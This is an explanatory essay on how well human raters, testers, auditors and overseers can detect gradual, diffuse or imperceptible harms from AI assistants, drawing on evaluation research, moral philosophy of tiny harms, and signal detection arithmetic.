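# Can human evaluators detect harms from AI that are gradual, diffuse or imperceptible?

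## Who judges AI systems for harm, and what they are shown

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns how to do this from a very large body of examples, in a process called training, rather than from rules written by people. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a product built around one or more of these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which processes text, images and audio, from the system that people use, which adds a chat interface, web access and often a filter that blocks harmful content.

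AI assistants can do harm, for instance by giving dangerous instructions or leaking private information, and developers and governments rely largely on people to notice it. An evaluator is anyone who judges whether an AI system's outputs or effects are harmful, including paid raters, expert testers, auditors, officials who supervise a system in use, and ordinary users who press a thumbs-down button. What evaluators see varies widely and limits which harms they can find.

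### How human judgements enter training and testing

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other material. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour, and human judgement matters most at this stage. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which replies they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make such replies more likely. In one common arrangement, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and then scores new replies in their place, so a limited number of human judgements guides the scoring of many replies that no person reads. Human preference is usually one signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply as signals.

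In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), preference raters saw a query with two responses side by side and chose the one they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". This method detects harm only to the extent that raters happen to dislike it. Safety raters judge harm more directly. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), they read a short scenario, a user's instruction and two actions an AI agent might take. They marked whether each action leaked sensitive information and whether it left out anything relevant to the task, then gave an overall preference.

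Raters work quickly. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed raters who compared two long answers with the source document beside them, and a plain comparison took about seven minutes on average. Commercial raters may have somewhat longer, but more to do. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a *Guardian* report in which a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models said her limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Google answered, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. That answer concerns how the ratings are used and does not change what raters see of the system.

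The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes the two most familiar ways developers test a finished model before release. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions that yields a score, so models can be compared. In red teaming, a group of people attacks the system to find its flaws. At OpenAI, as of May 2025, experienced staff also spent considerable time in open-ended conversation with each new model to judge whether it seemed helpful and respectful and followed the company's written principles. These testers see many whole conversations, but only their own, and only before launch. The safety tests that could by themselves block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user.

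Next, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small share of live users receives the new version. It compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between paired replies and patterns of use with those of everyone else. The user sees a conversation and reacts to a reply in it, while an analyst at the company sees a dashboard of totals. Developers keep collecting figures like these after release.

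Auditors work outside the development team, and sometimes the law requires their audits. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first in the United States to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor must examine figures for whole groups of applicants to find out whether a tool disadvantages people by race, ethnicity or sex. Advocates who asked why the law left out disability were told it would be too hard to measure, according to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose remarks appear in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). An auditor can therefore detect group disparities that no rater sees, but only for characteristics chosen in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that access was limited for evaluators who had no existing relationship with the company. Audits that cover a whole system, or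 the organisation that runs it, remain uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

An overseer is an evaluator with the authority to intervene in a deployed system, such as a caseworker who can reject an automated recommendation about a benefit claim. The law requires an overseer in some fields. Overseers typically review case files one at a time. Givens pointed out that most overseers are not AI experts and see little of how the system arrives at its output, so they need training in when to override it.

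| Evaluator | What they see | For how long | What they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rater | One request, two replies | Minutes | Which reply is better? |
| Safety rater | One request, one or more replies | Minutes | Does this reply do a particular harm? |
| Expert tester | Conversations of their own making | A period before release | Can I make the system misbehave? Does it seem right? |
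| User giving feedback | Their own conversation | The moment of a click | Do I like this reply? |
| Company analyst | A dashboard of totals | The length of a test, then continuously | Do users prefer the new version? |
| Auditor | Records and group figures, where access allows | One audit | Does the system meet a stated standard? |
| Overseer | A case file and a recommendation | One case | Should I accept this or step in? |

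The unit of evaluation is the material an evaluator sees and has to judge. It may be one reply, one conversation, a user's history or a population's figures. The table contains examples of all of these except a user's history. Raters and testers judge replies or conversations, while analysts and auditors mostly judge population figures. Only the user routinely has the whole history, but the feedback button lets them rate only the latest reply.

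### A student's year with an assistant

In an invented case, a student starts using an AI assistant in September for help with algebra. By December she asks it for essay outlines, and by February for drafts. In spring she consults it before answering a difficult message from a friend, and she seldom starts a piece of work without it. At eight replies a day, she receives 2,000 replies over 250 days of use, and each one is accurate, is polite and does what she asked.

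The case follows a pattern described in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Someone who relies on an AI companion for daily conversation may, over weeks or months, come to feel and make decisions differently, even though every response passes the standard safety tests. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the student may have gained more than she lost. But if she has been harmed, who was in a position to notice?

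A preference rater might see one of the 2,000 replies to the student next to an alternative, and could reasonably prefer a finished outline to a reply that tells her to try by herself. Reading all the replies two at a time, at the pace CH-Wang and colleagues measured, would take about 116 hours. The analyst's dashboard counts her as a daily user, which looks like success, and no overseer has her file. The student was present throughout, but she cannot observe how her year would have gone without the assistant.

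Before asking how careful or skilled evaluators are, we should ask which harms each kind of evaluator could notice at all. Suppose an assistant sends the same outline, word for word, to a student who asks once and to a student who has asked every week for months. A rater who sees only the request and the outline has to give both the same verdict. More expertise or time wouldn't help, because the rater can't see how often each student has asked.

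Judging single replies may still help detect slow harm, because some of what accumulates may be recognisable in each instance if the rater knows to look for it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments on people have tied a behaviour to an effect, a quick test of single outputs can stand in for the long study. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, already score an assistant's behaviour in a similar way, counting it as beneficial to guide a student's reasoning and detrimental to complete the task for the student without any instruction. A rater using that rule could object to the first essay outline the student receives. But the rule depends on evidence that somebody has to gather by following people over time.

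### Three layers of evaluation, unevenly covered

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) presents a widely used scheme that sorts evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including the outputs it produces under test. The human interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. In the paper's example of misinformation, evaluators would ask whether the system produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether trust in shared sources of information suffers. For the student, a capability evaluation would check whether the algebra is right. An interaction evaluation would test whether she can still write an essay alone in June, and a systemic evaluation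 would examine what happens to writing in a country where most students work as she does.

Each layer adds context that the one before it lacks, but the layers are not a ranking, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. Weidinger and colleagues say that some effects on users appear only over time, and that a harm may be too small to detect in individual interactions but clear at the level of the system.

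A human rater who scores isolated replies is still examining the model's output, so an evaluation can involve people without reaching the second layer. Ibrahim and colleagues accordingly class such studies as static. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current practice similarly, with human judges occasionally assessing outputs from the outside. In these studies, raters are used to measure the system, and nobody checks whether the system has changed the raters.

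Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field up to October 2023 and found that most evaluations of social and ethical harm were at the capability layer, and that evaluations at the other two layers were rare. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) reports that 69% of real-world AI harms occur in the interaction between people and AI, but less than 10% of safety evaluations examine that interaction. The 10% figure is based on the 2023 survey. The 69% figure comes from earlier work on reported incidents, which exclude harms that nobody noticed, so it is a poor guide to gradual, diffuse or imperceptible harms.

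More recent counts suggest that the imbalance has lasted. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, 93.8% used automated metrics, 1.1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits. The last three shares were higher, but still low, among papers on AI ethics (10.5%, 4.8% and 4.9%). A language model coded the papers from titles and abstracts, which may not mention a small human study, and safety was defined narrowly, so most work on social bias counted as ethics. Even so, the coding would have to be very wrong for studies of people to make up a substantial share of the safety papers.

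Developers' own publications supply little of the missing information. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored how fully developers and outside evaluators report on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64. All seven topics concern the model itself, and the study did not cover effects on people and society.

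Part of the explanation is practical. At the workshop the National Academies recorded, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people tend to measure what is easy to measure, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University named cost as a major barrier. A benchmark can run overnight, but by the end of a study that follows students for a school year, the developer may have replaced the model.

Researchers have begun to test AI systems over longer conversations, though Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that tests of a single exchange still dominate. They ran 48,540 conversations of six turns each with ten leading models. A program played the user, an AI judge scored the conversations, and human experts reviewed a sample. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers replies to opening messages and conversations of at most five turns. In a further check with a simulated user, a violation in the opening reply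 predicted later violations, which gives some support to short tests. But the conversations in both studies are shorter than one day of use for the student, who receives eight replies a day. *EUDAIMONIA* calls for studies that follow real users over time, because its conversations cannot show how attachment or dependence develops.

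## What makes a harm gradual, diffuse or imperceptible

Discussions of AI often conflate gradual, diffuse and imperceptible harms. A harm is gradual when it builds up through steps that are each too small or too ordinary to stand out. It is diffuse when it is spread across many people, so that it shows up in statistics for the group but not in any single case. It is imperceptible when the person affected, or an observer, cannot perceive it even when looking for it.

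Let h(i, t) be the harm that person i suffers at step t, where a step might be one reply from an assistant. A harm is gradual if h(i, t) adds up over the steps to something serious for at least one person, even though the harm at each step is slight or looks like an ordinary event. A harm is diffuse if it adds up across people to something serious, even though each person's total is small compared with the usual differences between people. Imperceptibility is a separate property, because whether anyone can perceive a harm depends on its kind as well as its size. People notice a mild toothache, for example, but miss a serious rise in blood pressure.

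A diffuse harm can also be a small added risk to everyone. Suppose a tool gives each of a million users an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that 5,000 of them would have suffered anyway. About 100 more people would suffer it. A doctor could easily see each injury, but no single case would show whether the tool contributed. Someone could detect the harm only by counting injuries across all users and finding about 5,100 instead of 5,000.

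### Each property alone, and all three together

A harm can be only gradual, only diffuse or only imperceptible. Suppose a man talks to an AI companion a little later every night, until after four months he is sleeping five hours instead of eight. The harm is gradual, but it affects only him, and he or anyone living with him could see the tiredness if they looked. If a route planner sends 600,000 drivers on a detour one afternoon and delays each of them by a minute, the harm is only diffuse. It doesn't build up, and any driver with a clock can perceive it, but a minute is unremarkable on a single journey, while the total is 10,000 hours. If an assistant misstates a dose to one patient, who takes it once and loses a tenth of her kidney function, the harm is sudden and affects only her, but it is imperceptible because she feels nothing and nobody watching her sees anything.

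A harm can also have all three properties at once. For example, a news summariser might erode its ten million regular users' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, so that over two years they go from judging 80 in 100 correctly to 79. No single summary would cause the drop, and no user would notice it. Testing one person wouldn't reveal it either, because scores ordinarily vary by more than a point between tests. Yet if each user judges 1,000 headlines a year, the drop would lead to 100 million extra mistakes annually.

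An imperceptible harm can still be detected, as the patient's damage would be by a blood test. The method of detection depends on which property the harm has. Comparing the man's sleep across months reveals how much he has lost, and adding up the drivers' delays across journeys reveals their lost time. Detecting the harm to the summariser's users would require combining all three methods, by testing the skill repeatedly over time in a large number of people.

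### Harms that evaluators miss for other reasons

Testers can miss a rare harm, even one that is obvious every time it happens, because they run too few trials. In *Reasons and Persons*, a work of moral philosophy, Parfit (1984) considers nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the risk would arise a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 63%.

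A delayed or concealed harm need not be gradual or imperceptible. Parfit gives the example of a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later. The harm arrives late without building up in steps that anyone experiences, and although the victim may never learn the cause, the cancer itself is perceptible. Similarly, if a company conceals a harm, someone with access to its records could read about it there.

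A harm is uncertain when an evaluator lacks the evidence to know whether it will occur or has occurred, and more evidence could settle the question. Parfit points out that people can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but cannot plausibly deny that a very small chance is a chance. An imperceptible harm therefore raises the question of whether it is a harm at all, which an improbable harm does not.

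Finally, people may notice a harm but not report it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) observes that the public often fails to report harms from AI, and attributes this to poor information and exclusion from the reporting process. It adds that developers have little incentive to publish problems that could expose them to legal or financial trouble. A better complaints procedure would help with these harms, but not with harms that the affected person doesn't notice.

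Real disasters mix these categories. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) notes that the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal caused immediate deaths, delayed illnesses and, in numerous people, painless, slightly harmful and "allegedly imperceptible" effects. "Allegedly" is the right word because a survivor who reports nothing may be unharmed, may have a harm that nobody could perceive unaided, or may have one that nobody asked about.

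Whether a harm is imperceptible also depends on who is trying to perceive it. A person who has become short-tempered from lack of sleep may sincerely feel fine while friends notice the change at once. Someone with a headache feels it, but an observer depends on what the sufferer says or shows. In the kidney case, neither the affected person nor an observer can perceive anything. Anyone who calls a harm from AI imperceptible should therefore specify who cannot perceive it, because asking users will uncover harms like the headache and miss harms like the bad temper.

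### The bandits, the torturers and the dial

Philosophers studied harms made up of tiny parts long before AI assistants existed. They usually asked whether a person does wrong by adding an amount too small to matter, but their cases work equally well for testing the definitions.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred baked beans. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that none of his victims would notice the loss of one bean. Glover replied with a principle of divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth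 of the harm. He applied it only to harms that come in degrees, where the only threshold is the smallest difference people can notice. It doesn't apply to elections, where a candidate who falls one vote short of victory wins nothing.

Parfit describes a case, the Bad Old Days, in which each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day each victim is in severe pain. In a second case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. Each victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

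The third well-known case involves only one person. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a medical device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each delivering slightly more electric current than the last. Each week he can stay at his current setting or receive $10,000 to advance by one, but he can never go back. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always seems to have a reason to take the money. If he keeps going, he eventually has up to $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

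| Case | A single act or step | All of them together |
|---|---|---|
| The second bean raid | One bean from each of 100 people: diffuse, and no villager notices | Every villager loses lunch: plain to everyone |
| The Harmless Torturers | An unfelt increase for each of 1,000 victims: diffuse and imperceptible | Severe pain for each victim: plain to everyone |
| The self-torturer | An unfelt increase for one man: imperceptible, not diffuse | Severe pain, built up over years: gradual, and plain when he compares it with 0 |

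The table shows that whether a harm is gradual, diffuse or imperceptible depends on the unit of evaluation. One bandit's raid on a hundred plates is diffuse, but the raid as a whole is ordinary robbery. Somebody who watches one bandit take one bean and somebody who looks at the plates afterwards are judging different units of the same raid. A claim that a harm is imperceptible therefore needs to specify whether it refers to one contribution or to the total.

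Quinn's man can also experience later stages in advance, which the student can't do and users of AI assistants usually can't. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* gives him a period of free experimentation at the start of each week, when he can try any setting before the dial returns to its place. He can compare 400 with 0 directly and see where the series is heading. His trouble is that each weekly choice looks reasonable by itself. Quinn's solution, according to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, is to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it, even though one further step would still look attractive when he got there.

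### Whether a harm can consist wholly of undetectable parts

One explanation of how imperceptible steps can add up to a perceptible harm is that each step does harm people, by an amount too small for them to notice. Parfit defends this with a case about relieving thirst, adapted from Glover. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among a thousand wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose a hundred people have already poured, and that from then on none of the men can notice an extra thousandth.

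If a pain cannot become better or worse unless the sufferer could notice, then each man's thirst is at least as bad after the 101st pint as after the 100th, and likewise for every later pint. If "at least as bad as" also carries over from one comparison to the next, as "at least as tall as" does, then a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be false. Parfit rejects the first, because someone can mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell, and people make small mistakes about their experiences in many other ways.

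Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that a series of wholly imperceptible steps from no pain to agony cannot exist. He doubts that differences in pain can be imperceptible, since what is bad about pain is how it feels. Suppose a victim faces a thousand switches and is asked at each setting whether he is in pain. He says no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If no two neighbouring settings differed perceptibly, he would have to give the same answer at every setting, and would still say no at 1,000. So at least one setting must differ perceptibly from its neighbour.

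Kagan expects the victim's reports to change gradually from "no pain" to "pain". The victim might first hesitate, then mention a faint discomfort. Between two neighbouring settings, the only change might be that he reports discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. He may also notice no difference when he compares neighbouring settings directly. Setting 66 may feel the same as setting 0 while setting 67 does not, in which case he can tell 66 and 67 apart only by comparing each with 0.

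*Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky's reply, appeared in the same year, and the dispute centres on vagueness. In the ancient puzzle of the heap, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing them all does. The word "pain" has a similarly blurred edge. Near that edge, a person asked about pain may answer yes on one occasion and no on another while feeling exactly the same, simply because they have to give an answer. If so, the answers must change somewhere in the series, but the feeling need not change at that point. Kagan had anticipated part of this objection. He held that spontaneous reports about one's own experience are evidence of that experience, so a difference in the reports indicates a difference in what the person feels. This argument is more convincing for a steady shift in how often someone says yes than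 for a single changed answer, and even a steady shift strictly shows only that the answers respond to the current.

Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is wrong. In his view, the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every case of this kind, but the threshold need not be perceptible. One repair of Kagan's argument relies on the controversial assumption that a person who can tell neither A from B nor B from C cannot tell A from C. Another assumes that some third state can always reveal the difference, as 0 did for settings 66 and 67. Gunnemyr finds this assumption problematic too.

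Kagan holds that a felt harm cannot be made wholly of undetectable parts, and Nefsky holds that it can. Their disagreement matters less for detecting harm than it seems to, because detection requires only that people's reports vary with the harm, and somewhere in the series they must. The practical difficulty is that the variation may be very small. To tell 10 reports of discomfort in 100 from 11, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter would need nearly 15,000 answers at each setting. If the share of "yes" answers rose evenly from none to all over the thousand settings, each step would add a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting one step near the middle would take about four million answers at each setting. Asking once at setting 0 and once at setting 1,000 would be enough to tell those two apart. So whichever philosopher is right about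 the feelings, a harm can be obvious as a whole even if nobody could in practice detect any of its parts singly.

Kagan's argument has two limits when applied to AI. It starts from two end points that the person can tell apart, but someone losing kidney function may never notice a difference, even between the start and the end. It also concerns pain, where the feeling is the harm. Kagan accepts that other parts of a person's well-being could plausibly diminish by imperceptible amounts, and people can lose skill, money or reputation without feeling any different.

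### Groups, societies and slow violence

Some harms have no single victim whose condition we could compare over time. In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties*, Lichtenberg (2010) argues that the classic picture of harm, in which individual actions have observable consequences for particular people, is no longer enough to explain how our behaviour affects others. Her examples come from household energy use and travel. Much of the law on AI is based on this classic picture, because a legal complaint normally needs a complainant who can point to an injury.

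In 2021, Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguished three types of harm from AI. Individual harm sets back the interests of a particular person, collective harm those of a group, and societal harm those of society at large. If a facial recognition system leads the police to arrest the wrong man, it harms him. If it makes more mistakes about people with his skin colour, it harms them as a group. If its use weakens equality before the law, it damages an interest that everyone shares, including people it always identifies correctly. Smuha argues that societal harm cannot be reduced to the other two types, and that remedies designed for them often fail to address it. One reason is that people seldom know that an AI system has affected them, or how, so nothing prompts them to complain. She looks to environmental law for alternatives, such as public monitoring and a right to go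 to court without proving personal injury.

Societal harm differs from diffuse harm in more than scale. The drivers' 10,000 lost hours are a sum of individual losses, which a sufficiently patient investigator could find one by one. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fake online content that lowers general trust without directly harming any one person. An investigator who examined every citizen for an injury might find none. The paper's review of 86 papers lists 50 sources of large-scale risk, including knowledge gaps, difficulty in perceiving harm and the cumulative effects of AI practices. It does not assess how plausible each source is, so it is evidence that scholars worry about unnoticed harm, not that such harm is common. The worry extends furthest in the theories of accumulative AI risk, in which many smaller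 disruptions weaken a society until it breaks, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI.

Writers on environmental justice use the term "slow violence" for damage that continues for years without ever producing a distinct event, such as the poisoning of a river. Applied to AI and human rights, the idea is that AI gradually weakens the assumptions behind those rights, as well as violating particular rights. Human rights law assumes that people can recognise an abuse of power and hold someone to account, which is harder when they cannot understand the system that made a decision about them. The reasons that once justified privacy, free expression and freedom of thought may also not fit the ways AI now affects them. Even broad readings of human dignity, the value on which the whole framework rests, may not cover the new problems.

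This argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how much has been eroded. It does identify a particular difficulty in interpreting complaints. If the harm consists partly in people losing the ability to recognise and contest what happens to them, a fall in complaints could mean that things have improved or worsened.

### What a harm is worse than

Anyone who claims that an assistant has harmed a person should name an outcome that is worse for that person and say what it is worse than. Showing that the person changed is not enough, because people ask for advice in order to change what they think or do. A student who writes differently in June than she did in September, for example, may just have learned something.

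Parfit gives a standard answer to the second part: an act harms someone if that person would have been harmed less had the agent acted otherwise. This compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which often differs from what came before. Suppose the student scores 62 on an essay written alone in September and 65 in June. Her writing has improved, and so has her own impression of it. But if she would have reached 71 without the assistant, it has lowered her score by six points, and she could not perceive that loss however closely she followed her own progress. Quinn's self-torturer doesn't have this problem because only the current changes his pain, so at setting 0 he feels both how he was before and how he would have been without the current. Students improve anyway, so a student's earlier work doesn't show how well she would be writing now without the assistant. The 71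 has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the scores of similar students who worked without one.

The choice of alternative also matters. The student might have scored 74 with an assistant that only gave hints, and she would have no score if she had found the course too hard and dropped it. Alastair Norcross holds that an act harms only relative to some alternative, and that the context of the conversation settles which one we mean. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against this view, and Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that Eggleston's account suffers from some of the same problems. Evaluators don't need to wait for this debate to be settled. "Worse than with no assistant" and "worse than with an assistant that gives hints" are different claims that call for different studies, and a report of harm that doesn't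 specify the alternative is hard to test.

Another complication is that several causes may each be enough to produce a harm. In one of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. On a simple comparison of what happens with and without each shot, neither person harms him. Parfit's answer in 1984 was that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He later decided that this appeal to combined effects was unnecessary, writing in a 1988 rough draft, *What We Together Do*, that "we never need to appeal to these effects". *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky's dissertation, instead argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

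The example matters for evaluation design however philosophers settle the question of blame. Suppose the student would otherwise have used a rival assistant that also writes her essays, and would again have scored 65. An A/B test between the two products would find no harm, although both leave her six points short of 71. Removing any one of the assistant's 2,000 replies would probably not change her score either. The loss appears only in a comparison with the score she would have got without any replies from either product.

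## How well people tell harmful outputs from harmless ones

Evaluators may fail to recognise a harm even when it is present in the material they see. For tasks like this, psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they raise an alarm.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An evaluator's judgment about whether a conversation is harmful has four possible outcomes. If the conversation is harmful, flagging it is a hit and failing to flag it is a miss. If the conversation is harmless, flagging it is a false alarm and not flagging it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of harmful conversations that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the evaluator flags.

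The theory assumes that every conversation leaves the evaluator with an impression of harm, which may be weak or strong. Harmless conversations produce a bell curve of impressions. Harmful ones produce a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards the strong end. The evaluator chooses a cut-off and raises an alarm whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

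d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell the cases apart. A positive c means the evaluator needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c means a little is enough.

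Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, depends on both how well someone tells harmful conversations from harmless ones (d') and how readily they flag conversations as harmful (c). Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations. Ana catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 35 of the others, while Ben catches 80 and wrongly flags 20. Both are right 80% of the time. Ana tells the two kinds apart better (her d' is 2.03 and Ben's is 1.68), but she flags too readily (her c is −0.63). If she moved to a neutral criterion, her accuracy would rise to about 84%. Ben's criterion is already neutral (c = 0), so he would need training or better information to reach that accuracy.

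Changing the criterion cannot help an evaluator whose sensitivity (d') is zero, such as the rater who cannot see how often each student has asked for the same outline. If she flags 30% of such outlines, she flags 30% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. A stricter instruction might raise both rates to 60%, but d' would still be 0.

To calculate d', researchers need to know which cases were harmful and have enough of them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, notes that checkers often catch all or none of a handful of errors, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the number of errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. This correction doesn't help when nobody knows which cases were harmful. For a harm like the student's, nobody knows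 which users' histories are harmful until a study has followed those users, so nobody can say before then how sensitive an evaluator of those histories is.

### When harmful cases are rare

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and an evaluator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645, d' is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40. This evaluator would be a capable judge by the standards of most psychological experiments. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be as follows.

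| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful conversations | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| 99,900 harmless conversations | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 correct rejections |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or about 1.6%, are correct. The evaluator is 95% accurate, but an evaluator who never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate and miss every harmful output. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, d' would have to be about 4.

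A second reading makes the flags much more accurate. If another evaluator with the same two rates re-read the flagged conversations, and made mistakes unrelated to the first evaluator's, 64 harmful and about 250 harmless conversations would remain flagged. About one flag in five would then be correct, but the evaluators would have to read 5% more and would miss 16 more harmful conversations.

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard rule, which is to raise an alarm only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one. β is the number of harmless cases divided by the number of harmful ones, multiplied by how much a false alarm matters relative to a miss. If the two mistakes matter equally, β here is 999. An evaluator with a d'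 of 2.49 who followed that rule would catch about 6 of the 100 harmful conversations and raise about 3 false alarms. The 80% hit rate makes sense only if a missed harm matters about 370 times as much as a false alarm. An evaluator who misses most rare harms may therefore be careful and skilled but treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

### Many weak judgements

Many weak judgements can together show that one version of an assistant is more harmful than another. Suppose a judge sees pairs of outputs, one from an old version and one from a slightly more harmful new version, and picks the new version's output as worse 52% of the time. On a single pair she is almost guessing, with a d' of about 0.07. Yet about 4,900 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of showing that her choices differ from a coin toss, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The company would then know that the new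 version is worse, but not which of its replies did harm.

The same arithmetic applies to a series of replies to one person. When errors are independent, the sensitivity of a combined judgement grows with the square root of the number of pieces of evidence. If each of the student's 2,000 replies carried evidence with a d' of 0.07, someone who could combine them all would reach a d' of about 3.2. If none of the replies carried any evidence, the combined d' would be zero however many that person read.

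Pooling judgments fails when evaluators make the same errors. If 4,900 people judge one pair, each with a 52% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 99.7% of the time. But people might also average 52% because they all get the same 52% of pairs right. The majority then does no better than one person, even though measures of agreement such as Cohen's kappa would be very high.

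A preference that judges share can even reverse the result. Suppose the new version is more harmful but also more polite, and its politeness sways enough judges that they pick it as the worse one only 48% of the time. Comparing another 4,900 pairs would then give equally convincing evidence that the old version is the harmful one. Hiring more judges from the same pool would make the company more confident in that mistake.

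### Inaccurate outputs and unfair ones

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this theory to people who supervise AI in high-risk settings. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well an overseer distinguishes erroneous outputs from sound ones, and response bias, which the criterion measures, is the tendency to report an error given the evidence. They group the influences on both into features of the task, the system and the person. System design does seem to matter. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), people's success at catching errors in data that an AI had extracted depended on what information they received beforehand and how the researchers presented it during the task.

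Hits and false alarms are straightforward to count when the harm is inaccuracy, because a later biopsy or a repaid loan can often reveal the right answer. For unfairness, Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a standard. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and these are exactly the applicants who meet the job's requirements. If fairness means equal selection rates, the tool is unfair and an overseer who objects scores a hit. If it means equal treatment of qualified applicants, the tool is fair and the same objection is a false alarm.

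The law may not settle which standard an overseer should use to judge whether an output is harmful. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a provider that sells a tool for selecting job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an overseer at the company using the tool must accept the provider's view of fairness. If the two companies have different standards, nobody can say how often the overseer was right.

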